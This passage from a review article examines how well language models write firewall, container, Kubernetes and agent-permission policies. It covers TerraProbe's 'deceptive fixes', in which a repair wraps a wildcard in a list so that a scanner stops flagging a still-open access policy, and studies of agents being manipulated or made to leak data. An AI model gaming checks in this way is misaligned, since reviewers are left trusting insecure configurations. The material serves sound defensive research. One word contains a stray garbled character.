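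The choice of faults also limits what Cornetto tests. Two of its 27 fault types involve access lists, and both add a rule at the top of the list that blocks wanted traffic. A few others remove or misapply route filters, which can leak routes to outsiders. No scenario requires the model to find and tighten an access list that lets too much traffic through.

NetConfArena tests for unwanted behavior only if the task explicitly prohibits it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass every test and still leak routes. The benchmark's six categories cover routing and tunnels but not firewalls. Access lists appear, but mainly to select routes.

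One of its example runs shows how useful an explicit prohibition can be. The task required that one of four routers be unable to reach a certain network. The agent first cut off the wrong router and accidentally overwrote an earlier setting. It noticed both errors when it checked the routes, corrected them, and confirmed that test messages from the intended router failed while those from two others got through. However, it blocked the connection by removing the route rather than filtering packets, so the connection could work again if somebody later added another route.

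NetInspector addresses forbidden access by testing whether a model recognizes a conflict between two written requests. It does not send any traffic through a firewall.

This gap is part of a wider one. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on using language models to run networks and computer services, with searches up to August 2026. It found fairly strong evidence for systems that only read data and help with diagnosis, but much less complete evidence for systems that change configurations.

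None of the studies in this section loaded a model's access list onto a firewall and then tried the connections it was supposed to refuse, so we can't use their success rates to estimate how often a generated firewall allows connections it shouldn't. Clarify already uses a Batfish function that can search an access list for packets with given properties. A benchmark could use the same function to check whether the generated rules allow anything outside a list of permitted connections.

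## Container settings and system-call filters

The firewall benchmarks lacked a list of permitted connections, which is hard to write for a whole network. For a single container, a practical way to get such a list is to run the program and record what it uses. Several recent studies of container settings do this, some using a language model to turn the records into a configuration and others using one to write tests that make the program do more, so that more is recorded.

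### Five settings that confine a container

A container shares the host's kernel, so a program that takes control of the kernel can reach everything else on that host. Five settings do most of the work of preventing this:

| Setting | What it limits | Example of a loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| User identity | The files and processes the program may touch | The program runs as root, the administrator account |
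| Capabilities | The parts of root's power that the program holds | The program can attach disks to the system |
| Mounted files | The host's folders that appear inside the container | The program can change the host's own files |
| Network rules | The machines that the program can contact | Stolen data can leave the container |
| System-call filter | The requests that reach the kernel | An attacker can use a flaw in a call the program never needed |

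*BEACON* (Kang, Marin et al., 2025) counts 38 capabilities in Linux, of which Docker grants 14 by default. It also shows that filtering system calls is not enough on its own, because most network programs need the call `socket`, which a compromised container can also use to create "raw" sockets and attack its neighbors. Blocking `socket` would disable these programs, whereas removing the NET_RAW capability stops only the raw sockets.

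The settings can't replace one another. Geiger (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat, argues in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* that a network filter can catch data being sent out but not an attack on the kernel, while stronger kernel isolation can stop the attack but not the data leak. Linux also has AppArmor and SELinux, which add rules about individual files and actions. Even when every setting is correct, containers still share a kernel. Microsoft has advised its cloud customers to trust only a hypervisor, which gives each guest its own kernel, when running hostile programs side by side.

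### General knowledge and facts about the system

The right value for most of these settings depends on the program. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (Shaikh, 2026) measured how much this matters on a simulated healthcare system of 36 services with 31 deliberate misconfigurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large each tried to correct every misconfiguration twice, once with only the scanner's finding and the current file, and once with added facts from the running system, such as which services call each other and which stored passwords each service may read.

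Six of the corrections followed from the finding itself, and the models got 23 of 24 right both with and without the extra facts. The other 25 depended on the system, and there the share of correct answers rose from 11.1% to 78.0%. These are some of the results:

| What the model had to correct | Correct without system facts | Correct with system facts |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords built into a program's image | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
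| Network policies | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Capabilities | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Roles (permission to use Kubernetes itself) | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Rules about images and pod security | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Shaikh chose those 25 cases so that the finding did not contain the answer, so the 11.1% does not show how often models err in everyday use. In 88 of 99 attempts, the models wrote a standard correction that would satisfy the scanner but lacked the necessary fact. They made up names for stored passwords, cut off traffic that a service needed, or removed the capability that let it open its port. Most of these errors would stop something from working.

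The errors in roles are more dangerous. Even with the facts in the prompt, the models often gave a service access to the right type of object without naming the particular one. In Kubernetes, this grants access to every object of that type in the namespace. Extra facts could also lead to errors. When the prompt included the identifier of the image in use, three of the four models changed which image a claims service ran, although it should have stayed the same. Shaikh graded the text of each correction and did not run the corrected services.

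### KubeGuard

*KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that supplies such facts from logs. The system writes or tightens three kinds of Kubernetes file: roles, network policies, and deployment files, which set the user a program runs as, its capabilities and its ports. The logs cover requests to Kubernetes, network connections, and events inside the containers, such as a program starting or writing to a file. Software shortens the logs by up to 99.96% by keeping only one copy of each value in each field.

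The model then works through a chain of prompts, and its answers feed into later prompts. To tighten a role, it:

1. summarizes the requests in the logs;
2. looks for risks in the deployment file;
3. looks for excessive permissions in the role;
4. matches the role's permissions against the logs;
5. recommends what to remove;
6. rewrites the role.

An operator reviews the new file before using it.

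Sgan Cohen and colleagues first compared three models on writing network policies. With a single plain prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.750, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.764 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.700. The chain raised GPT-4o to 0.935 and Claude to 0.827. Gemini reached 0.784 with the chain but did better, at 0.827, with one prompt that set out the steps. All three models are now old. The researchers then ran every task with GPT-4o and with Llama 3.1 8B, which a company can run on its own machines:

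| Task | GPT-4o (F1) | Llama 3.1 8B (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Write a role | 1.00 | 0.607 |
| Write a network policy | 0.935 | 0.793 |
| Tighten a role | 0.953 | 0.808 |
| Tighten a network policy | 0.961 | 0.504 |
| Tighten a deployment file | 0.929 | 0.728 |

Without the matching step, GPT-4o's score for tightening network policies fell from 0.961 to 0.652. Its remaining errors included keeping permissions that never appeared in the logs, mainly for supporting services such as the MongoDB database. Llama sometimes added permissions for storage the program had not used.

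A conventional program, audit2rbac, also writes roles from logs. It included every permission it should have, but only about a fifth of what it wrote was necessary, while GPT-4o made no errors. This comparison is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because audit2rbac groups the logs by user and KubeGuard groups them by pod. A conventional program that worked pod by pod might also do well.

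### Behavior missing from the logs

KubeGuard scores a permission as correct if the logs contain evidence for it. Suppose the logs come from June, but a shop's software needs to read one extra password when it closes its accounts in December. A role without that permission would get a perfect score, and the software would fail in December. The scores measure how closely a model follows the logs, not whether the logs are complete.

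Sgan Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs representative traffic. They ran two demonstration online shops for a week. The condensed network and container logs had nearly stopped changing after about four hours, and the logs of Kubernetes requests after 1.75 days. But the traffic came from programs that imitate customers. Once such a program has performed every action it was written to perform, the logs stop changing, even if the shop has functions the program never uses.

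Configurations written from logs can also allow too much access. In a log, an intruder's connection or an unwanted feature looks like any other activity. The model is told to look for anomalies in one step of writing network policies, but the study doesn't separately test whether it finds them. The condensed logs also don't appear to record which values belonged together. If a service reads passwords and deletes temporary jobs, the condensed log lists two actions and two types of object, so a role that also let the service delete passwords would match it. GPT-4o's perfect score suggests that this caused no errors when it wrote roles for the two shops, though it might cause some for a more complicated service.

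### Tests from a model, filters from a trace

For system-call filters, two research teams have used the model only to write tests that make the program do as many different things as possible. A tracing tool records the system calls, and an ordinary program turns the record into an allow-list. *Seccomp profiling with Dynamic Analysis via ChatGPT-assisted Test Code Generation* (2024) describes an early version of this method.

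Working at Huawei's Helsinki System Security Lab, Vo and Liljestrand (2026) applied this method to three widely used programs in *AI-assisted sandboxing container policy generation*. For the database PostgreSQL, their software collected the official documentation, and the model extracted 16 features from it. The model devised 102 scenarios, including errors, heavy loads and simultaneous users, and turned them into 439 test scripts. If a script failed to run, the model tried up to three times to repair it. The software ran the working scripts again under the tracing tool and built the filter from the calls it recorded, together with a risk score for each call.

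| Program | Tests generated | System calls allowed | Attack patterns blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 439 | 155 | 24 of 25 |
| Elasticsearch | 351 | 138 | 24 of 25 |
| Memcached | 489 | 63 | 20 of 20 |

These filters are much tighter than Docker's default, but Vo and Liljestrand don't report how many of the attack patterns the default would have blocked, so the improvement is unknown. Removing capabilities also helped block attacks, so the results may not be due to the filters alone.

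They also planned to run a fifth of the tests with the filter in place to check that the programs still work, but they report no results. If those tests were also used to build the filter, they would pass almost automatically, so a convincing check would need new tests.

With this division of labor, a bad test from the model usually leaves a call out of the trace, so the filter blocks something the program needs. A model that wrote the filter itself could just as easily allow a dangerous call that the program never makes. The method still tends to allow too many calls, because tests based on the full documentation exercise features that a particular company running PostgreSQL may never use.

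### How much the tests miss

In *Hybrid Seccomp Profiling with LLM Assistance for Container Security*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a model write 114,718 tests for PostgreSQL, far more than Vo and Liljestrand's 439. Nearly all were inspired by questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. The trace contained 93 system calls, compared with 155 in Vo and Liljestrand's. The two teams may have used different versions or traced different parts of the container, but the number of tests is a poor guide to how many calls a filter will allow. Neither team names its model.

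Ahn and colleagues also estimated how many calls each program could make. They traced the connections between library functions and system calls, and resolved by hand the cases that software could not. These are the results for programs built with musl, a small version of the standard C library:

| Program | Calls seen in tests | Calls in the reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Redis | 67 | 80 |
| Nginx | 71 | 99 |
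| Memcached | 44 | 81 |
| Apache | 56 | 56 |
| PostgreSQL | 92 | 100 |

For Memcached, the tests produced little more than half as many system calls as the reference set contains. The comparison is rough, because some of the remaining calls in that set may never occur in practice and the reference sets describe the programs outside a container. It still shows that thousands of tests can leave a large gap in coverage.

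The older alternative is static analysis, which examines a program's code to find every call it might make. This should err towards allowing too many calls, but it also missed some. For PostgreSQL in a standard container, a filter from the tool Confine allowed 249 calls but lacked two that the tests triggered. Ahn and colleagues therefore propose allowing any call that either method finds. They plan to count the calls that only static analysis found and raise an alarm if a program makes them too often. They accept that attackers will have more calls to exploit in exchange for fewer crashes.

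The tool Prof-gen combines the two methods without a language model. According to the survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), its filters were 20.2% more compact than Confine's and blocked 36.4% more of the system calls linked to known vulnerabilities.

Programs often make the missing system calls in everyday use. Kang and colleagues, whose tool also works without a language model, ran containers with different start-up options and workloads and found 16.5% more system calls on average. The database Redis, for example, makes extra calls when it saves data to disk. A filter built from a trace without any writes would let Redis start normally but block it from saving.

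### Filters written from memory

No published study appears to have compared a seccomp filter that a model wrote from memory with one built from a trace. Shaikh's results suggest that the filter written from memory would do worse, since the right list of system calls depends on details that a model can't recall. In tests by Ahn and colleagues, Apache made 56 different system calls when built with musl and 65 when built with the more common library, glibc, so a filter written from memory for "Apache" could be right for one build and wrong for the other.

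A model can still help with a first draft. Agent Safehouse's *Generate a Custom sandbox-exec Profile with an LLM* offers a prompt for writing rules to sandbox a coding agent on a Mac. The prompt tells the model to read the project's existing profiles first, so it at least has working examples to use instead of memory, but the project gives no measurements. Kubernetes advises people to write their own seccomp settings only if they need fine-grained control.

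### Dockerfiles, Compose files and AppArmor

Few studies have measured how well models write the other files that confine containers. Sha, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic generation of AppArmor security policies based on large language models*, had a model write AppArmor rules using static analysis and logs from extensive runs. They report that the rules were comprehensive and did not interfere with normal operation. But their comparison with default policies doesn't show how much unnecessary access the rules still allowed. No comparable study of SELinux policies was found.

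Dockerfiles, which contain the instructions for building Docker images, and Compose files, which start several containers together, are probably among the configurations people most often ask models to write. Yet no study seems to have measured how often the generated files are too permissive. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) lists excessive privileges, leaked passwords and exposed ports among the common faults in existing files.

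*Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) provides a baseline for such a study. It reports at least one misconfiguration in 98.0% of about 53,000 published images, though that figure includes minor omissions such as a missing health check. A more useful baseline is the 79.1% of images that had no dedicated user, so their programs run as root unless someone changes the setting.

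Generated Kubernetes files have received more attention, but a high score may reflect very little security testing. In *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation*, Kozachok, Bakaev and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on examples from DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Its files passed every check on 183 of 200 synthetic tasks. The security check covered only a minimal set of critical rules, and it accounted for none of the 43 failures in an earlier run.

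## Whether feedback and repair remove the flaws

Most of the error rates so far describe a model's first attempt, but software can check the file and send any errors back to the model for another try. This removes many of the findings that scanners report. It is less certain whether it removes the underlying weaknesses, because most studies use the same scanner to guide the repair and to grade it.

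### What the loop can guarantee

In the usual loop, a model writes a file, a checker tests it, and the model uses the checker's message to write a new version. This repeats until the file passes or the attempts run out. The checker may be Terraform's validation command, a scanner, a trial deployment or, for routers, a network simulator such as Batfish.

If a repair loop ends in a pass, the final file satisfies everything the checker tests, but it may still have other flaws. Suppose 100 generated files contain 40 flaws that a scanner has rules for and 20 that it doesn't. A perfect loop removes the 40 and leaves the 20. If five of the repairs only hide a flaw from the scanner, 25 flaws remain and the scanner reports none. A solver that compares an access policy with an upper limit on the access allowed gives a stronger guarantee, but someone has to write that limit.

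### Repairs that undo earlier work

A repair can also break something that was correct. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) tracked 30 Checkov rules through up to five rounds of repair. The researchers gave the requests from IaC-Eval to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, both now old, and sent them the errors from Terraform's validation and Checkov.

The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% in the first versions to 83.1% after three rounds. It then barely changed, at 83.4% after the fourth round and 82.6% after the fifth. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three rounds. The dip in the fifth round is weak evidence for that limit, because files that pass every check leave the loop, so the later averages cover only the files that earlier rounds had not fully fixed.

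Rep和air steps introduced at least one regression in 24.8% of cases by a looser count and 5.2% by a strict one. Under the strict count, a regression means that a check passed for every resource before the step and failed for every resource after it. The looser count also includes cases such as a file with two encrypted storage buckets, one of which is unencrypted after the repair.

Agyekum and Santos prefer the strict count and attribute most of the difference to measurement. But an attacker needs only one exposed bucket, so the strict count misses real damage. The looser count overcounts, because it records a regression when one bucket passes and the other fails both before and after a repair, although nothing has changed. The true rate is between the two.

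The uncertainty is greatest for access-control checks, which account for 38.5% of regressions on the looser count and 9.2% on the strict one. The counts differ because a file often contains several access policies. The three checks that most often switched between passing and failing also concern these policies.

Large rewrites were riskier than small edits. Steps with a regression, by the looser count, changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other steps. In 79% of the steps with a regression, the model had substantially changed which resources the file contained.

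### TerraProbe and the deceptive fix

TerraProbe, by Alsaid and colleagues, tests whether a repair that satisfies the scanner has removed the weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded, each produced 96 repairs, 28 for Terraform files with one planted defect and 68 for files from real public projects. The models received the file, the name of the Checkov rule and the lines that broke it, with instructions to write a minimal patch but no explanation of the danger. They had one attempt at each repair.

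The study applies five layers of checks:

| Layer | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Checkov no longer reports the original finding | 83.3% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| 2. Checkov reports no findings in the whole file | 10.4% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| 3. The file passes Terraform's validation | 90.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| 4. Terraform can plan what it would build | 39.6% | 43.8% | 48.0% |
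| 5. Software can compare that plan with the original file's plan | 38.5% | 42.7% | 47.0% |

A file can fail one layer and pass the next, so the layers do not form a strict sequence. The steep drops at the second and fourth layers are also partly due to how the test was set up. At the second, many files fail because of other faults that the prompt told the models to leave alone. At the fourth, many real projects depended on components that the test environment couldn't load. When the researchers supplied substitutes, 45 of Gemini's real-project repairs reached the fifth layer, up from 14.

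People then judged repairs that reached the fifth layer. For the planted defects, 68 of 69 repairs across the three models removed the weakness. For the real projects, the judges examined 14 repairs per model and called 10 of Gemini's, 9 of GPT-4o's and 8 of Claude's "deceptive fixes", which stop the scanner from flagging the weakness but leave it in place. The term describes the result, and the study has no evidence that the models intended to evade the rule.

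One of the cases involved a policy that allowed every action on every storage bucket. In simplified form, with invented names, the policy might begin as:

`{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:*", "Resource": "*"}`

Suppose the scanner objects to any statement whose resource is the plain text `"*"`. The model replaces the statement with two:

`{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject", "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::app-logs/*"}`

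`{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:*", "Resource": ["*"]}`

The first new statement permits reading from a single bucket, which looks like a sensible restriction. The second puts the asterisk inside a list, which AWS treats exactly like the plain text but the scanner's rule doesn't match. Since AWS allows a request that matches either statement, the holder can still read, change or delete anything in any bucket. A solver would find the old and new policies equivalent.

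A real repair would remove the second statement. But the model had no information about whether the program also needs to write to the bucket or use another one, so keeping the broad permission is the only choice certain not to break the program.

The example shows that deceptive fixes are possible, but TerraProbe is poor evidence of how common they are. With the substitute components in place, the judges examined 31 of Gemini's repairs and found no deceptive fixes. These appear to be the repairs that had previously failed to reach the fifth layer, since 14 of the 45 had reached it. If so, Gemini's rate for real projects was 10 in 45, or 22%, rather than the 71.4% (10 in 14) that TerraProbe emphasizes.

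Nine of Gemini's ten cases also involve a single rule, CKV2_AWS_11. Alsaid and colleagues describe it as a rule against wildcards in access policies, but Checkov's index lists it as a check that private networks keep traffic logs. Rearranging an access policy could not satisfy that check. The researchers may have given the wrong rule number, or the cases may not be what they describe. Some of the reported percentages are also impossible. For example, the paper reports that 80.0% of GPT-4o's nine deceptive fixes introduced new findings, which would be 7.2 fixes.

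### New faults and unnecessary changes

*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tests repairs for side effects. A repair counts as verified if the file parses, the original finding is gone and no new finding has appeared. The study also measures how many lines the model changed, but a large change does not count as a failure.

The test set has 50 Terraform and 20 Kubernetes files, all from Checkov's own test suite. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick tried to repair each file in three ways. The first prompt simply asked for the security fault to be fixed. The second named the rule and the affected resource, and required an answer in a structured format. The third method began with the second prompt and allowed up to two retries with the checker's results. These are the shares of verified repairs for Terraform:

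| Model | General request | Rule named | Rule named, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

In one case, the checker flagged an unencrypted disk, and Sonnet responded by removing the server's public address. A hurried reviewer might well have accepted that change as a security improvement. After the checker reported that the disk was still unencrypted, Sonnet encrypted it. Nearly all successful repairs came on the first or second attempt.

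Part of the gain may come from how the test works. Many of the Terraform files contain several faulty resources, and the checker applies the rule to the whole file. A model that corrects only the resource named in its prompt can therefore fail, and the feedback then identifies the others that need correcting. Chauhan suggests that naming one resource leads models to leave the rest uncorrected, and that the structured format also causes errors.

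Feedback helped most with publicly exposed resources, where verified repairs rose from 17% with the general request to 94% with retries. For over-permissive access, they rose from 46% to 71%. The 71% is an average across models that differed widely, with Opus at 88% and Maverick at 50%, although each model's figure comes from only eight files.

Few of the final Terraform repairs made with retries introduced a new finding (2% for Opus, 8% for Sonnet and 6% for Maverick). The median repair with retries changed lines equal to 11% to 15% of the original file, depending on the model, compared with 16% to 48% with the general request. However, Sonnet failed with retries on three files that it had repaired with the general request.

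Both Claude models produced a verified repair for every Kubernetes file, whichever method they used. Across all 70 files, Maverick with retries produced verified repairs for 78.6%, compared with 61.4% for Opus with the general request, and each verified repair cost less than a tenth as much. Running a checker can therefore matter more than choosing a stronger model. But verification depends only on Checkov's results, so a deceptive fix like the one above would pass if it caused no new findings.

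### Finding the fault and fixing it

The largest repair study, *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* by Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), tested how much it helps to tell a model what is wrong. It used 10,000 Kubernetes files with 13,495 misconfigurations. The paper's text mentions five models, but the results cover six, of which only GPT-5.4 is at all recent.

The models first received only the faulty file. In later tests they also received the type of fault, such as a missing network policy, and then a description of it. A repair counted as successful if the new file followed Kubernetes' official format and three scanners found nothing wrong. The last test added Kubecurity, an ordinary program that corrects format errors before and after the model works on the file.

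| Model | File only | Type of fault named | Description and Kubecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.38% | 89.90% | 98.60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 38.38% | 87.54% | 98.50% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.71% | 86.24% | 97.04% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.76% | 81.37% | 93.98% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.40% | 87.60% | 97.53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.65% | 83.66% | 98.02% |

When given the type of fault, all six models corrected more than 80% of the faults, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 37 percentage points to 9. This suggests that models have more difficulty finding faults than fixing them, and that their ability to find faults varies more than their ability to fix them.

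Telling the model the fault type probably helps less than the table implies. When GPT-5.4 received only the file, 30.49% of its answers did not parse, a problem unrelated to finding the fault. Among the answers that parsed, it corrected the fault in about 64%, compared with about 92% when it knew the fault type. Naming a fault shouldn't make a model much better at writing valid files, so the prompts may have differed in other ways too.

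Telling the model the type of fault also did not reduce the number of new ones. GPT-5.4's repairs introduced 391 new misconfigurations with only the file and 519 with the file and the type. Kubecurity and the description together reduced the number to 79. Ghorab and colleagues credit the description alone with part of the reduction, but for five of the six models the counts with the description are identical to those with only the file, which looks like a copying error.

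Most of these repairs probably had little to do with access. In another count by Ghorab and colleagues, also of 10,000 public Kubernetes files, the scanners rated 60.19% of misconfigurations as low severity and only 1.54% as high. The researchers also didn't run the repaired files, so some may no longer work.

The practical lesson is to use a scanner to find the faults it can detect and a model to fix them. But a scanner often can't identify an unneeded permission without information about the task. Shaikh's study showed that even an identified fault can be hard to fix if the right value depends on facts about the running system.

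### Several agents with tools

More elaborate systems divide the work among several agents. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) describes one called MACOG. One agent plans the resources and their connections, and another turns the plan into Terraform. Others run validation, security checks, cost estimates and a trial deployment. These checking agents mostly pass on results from ordinary tools, so they depend less on one model noticing another's mistakes. MACOG turns each error into a small edit to the plan or the code instead of asking for a new file.

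GPT-5 solved 35.83% of IaC-Eval tasks when it received error messages in an ordinary conversation, 54.90% when it saw similar solved tasks, and 74.02% with MACOG. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 36.81% with error messages and 60.13% with MACOG. Removing MACOG's trial deployment lowered GPT-5's score to 56.93%, the largest drop from removing any one part. Removing the security agent lowered it to 61.45%.

These gains need confirmation. The caption of the main results table labels the MACOG scores "placeholder values", although the same figures appear elsewhere in the paper as results. The starting scores are also oddly low. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-5 solved only 12.53% of tasks, less than half the share that Jana and colleagues measured for the older GPT-4.1 under similar conditions.

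Even if the scores are right, they give little evidence about excess access, because IaC-Eval doesn't check how much a role's policy allows. Khan and colleagues check for least privilege with separate rules inside the loop, but they don't report how many of the finished files pass.

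## Policies that models write to confine AI agents

Engineers cannot write new rules for every request an AI agent receives, so some developers now have a model write the rules that confine another model or a copy of itself. Few studies have measured the results, and the most thorough one covers messages and personal data, not files and network ports.

### Rules learned from conversations

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that deals with a company's agent on a user's behalf, for example to book a trip. The company's agent may try to extract private details or push the assistant into something the user doesn't want. Two filters, which the researchers call firewalls, protect the assistant.

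The first filter handles incoming messages. A model converts each message into a form with fixed fields, such as the price per night. An ordinary program then deletes any field or value that the rules don't allow and replaces names with labels such as "hotel_3", so a hidden instruction has no field to go in. The second filter rewrites the user's data before the assistant sees it, so that a home address becomes "the Paris area". This filter never receives the other agent's messages, so that agent can't influence it.

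Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the rules for both filters from logs of earlier conversations. It wrote a separate set for travel, real estate and insurance, each based on two fictional users, and nobody corrected the rules by hand. Abdelnabi and colleagues then tested four models, all since superseded, on a benchmark of 864 attacks. These are the results for travel:

| Model | Leaks, without and with firewalls | Successful manipulation, without and with | Parts of the task covered during leak tests, without and with |
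|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5%, 7.8% | 55.3%, 3.3% | 96.6%, 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2%, 9.2% | 32.6%, 2.3% | 90.5%, 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8%, 7.3% | 4.3%, 1.1% | 95.2%, 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6%, 8.1% | 18.9%, 1.2% | 83.1%, 96.2% |

The firewalls caused little loss of completed work. Two models covered more of the task with them, perhaps because they had less irrelevant text to process, while Gemini 2.5 Pro covered about four percentage points less. The margins of error overlap, but Gemini's coverage fell by a similar amount in the manipulation tests, so the drop is probably real.

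Travel was easier than the other two domains. Averaged over all three, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data in 16.8% of attacks, compared with about 10% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so writing the rules evidently did not help Claude follow them.

Much of the protection comes from the incoming filter, which is an ordinary program. With that filter alone, the rate of successful manipulation of GPT-5 fell from 55.3% to 1.1%. With only the outgoing filter, where a model applies the rules, it fell to 30.8%. Preventing leaks took both filters, since either one alone still let through more than a fifth of the leak attacks.

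The rules carried over well to users whose conversations Claude had not read. GPT-5's leak rate was 9.1% for these users and 6.4% for the original two, and the other models' rates rose by about two points or less. Rules based on fewer conversations also worked well, but that test had only 12 leak attacks and 12 manipulation attacks. Rules from one user's logs let through one leak, and rules from a quarter of the logs let through one manipulation. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not try one domain's rules in another, and they consider doing so undesirable. An allergy, for instance, is relevant to a travel agent but not to an estate agent.

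Nearly all the remaining leaks came from rules that were too loose, the same kind of error as a wildcard in an access policy. In one case the assistant mentioned "rock climbing and scuba diving" when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. In others, a rule allowed a general field such as recent insurance claims, but the stored record also listed specific equipment and amounts. No leak involved an attacker defeating the checking program.

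Abdelnabi and colleagues expected a model that read only ordinary conversations to write over-permissive rules, so they also gave Claude examples of attacks when it wrote the data rules. The container logs in the KubeGuard study contained no such examples of what to forbid. Abdelnabi's team didn't measure how much the examples helped. They also tested only attacks from outside, so the results don't show whether the rules would hold against an assistant that was trying to get around them.

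### Permissions computed for each task

Companies often give an agent every permission that its role might require. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a narrower approach, in which a model reads the task before the agent starts and predicts which of 15 permissions the agent will need, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company.

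The data consisted of 600 tasks at an invented company, 100 of them reserved for testing. Noyan compared Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples, with RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model trained on the other 500 tasks:

| Result on the 100 test tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Granted at least one unneeded permission | 42% | 23% |
| Withheld at least one needed permission | 11% | 21% |

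Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for real use: the model should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and its average precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needs) should be at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. At its most permissive setting, Haiku withheld a needed permission in 10% of tasks, but its precision fell to 0.70. RoBERTa reached a precision of 0.94 at its strictest setting but withheld a needed permission in 27% of tasks.

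Even so, the errors are small compared with the excess access in ordinary practice. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, for a total of 31. Limiting agents to their department's permissions left an average weight of 22.4 per task. RoBERTa's recommended setting left 4.9, of which only about 0.5 was unneeded, but about one task in five lacked a permission it needed.

At that setting, a quarter of the unneeded permissions RoBERTa granted were for reading the database. That permission covers both harmless and sensitive tables, so no model could grant access to only the harmless ones. Noyan argues that dividing such permissions more finely would now help more than improving the classifier.

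Noyan also wrote three fixed rules as a backup, each forbidding a dangerous pair of permissions, such as reading the database and making web requests. With RoBERTa in place, the rules never removed anything. Without it, they blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments, because each department held both permissions in a forbidden pair even when the task used only one.

Noyan compared the predictions with a list of correct permissions and didn't run an agent, so the study doesn't show how an agent would perform without a permission it needed. An attacker who can alter the task description could also cause the classifier to grant extra permissions.

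### Rules that people write for their agents

No study has had people and models write agent policies for the same tasks. The closest human comparison is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people who did not work in software supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

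One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the cases that Claude Sonnet 5 referred to them. The third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The group with its own rules blocked 39.6% of unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that decided everything and 53.9% for the group with Claude's help. Only the difference from the group that decided everything remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later instead of assigning them at random.

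People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules alone determined very little. People then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. But "ask" was often a sensible choice, because people, like Noyan's classifier, had to work with categories that were too broad. A rule against all spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride that the user had requested. People chose "never" most often for private information, the only category in which the day's tasks required nothing.

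Claude Sonnet 5 referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, along with 3 of the 11 actions that the tasks required. If the system had blocked these ten actions instead of asking, it would have stopped every unrequested action but also three that the tasks required. Eighteen actions are too few to establish an error rate.

The same model was less dependable when it had to turn a general rule into settings for particular tools. In a separate test, Claude assigned each of 120 tools to categories such as spending or deleting. A "never" rule based on those labels would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the others. For 5 of 10 difficult tools, the labels for what the tool does changed between runs. Yan concludes that the method isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

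### Checks between the writer and the sandbox

In these three studies, nothing stops an overly broad rule from taking effect. Other designs have an ordinary program check the policy first.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, start from the assumption that an agent will eventually turn malicious. Their design gives separate rights to the agent, to a sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads, and to the monitor that enforces the rules. For every item *e*, such as a file or a network connection, the rights *P* must satisfy

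P(*e*, sandbox) ⊆ P(*e*, agent) ⊆ P(*e*, monitor)

A solver checks each policy against this condition. In an invented example, it would give these results:

| Item | Agent's rights | Sandbox's rights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | read, write | read | accepted |
| Outgoing connection | send, receive | none | accepted |
| Password file | refer to it without reading it | read | rejected |

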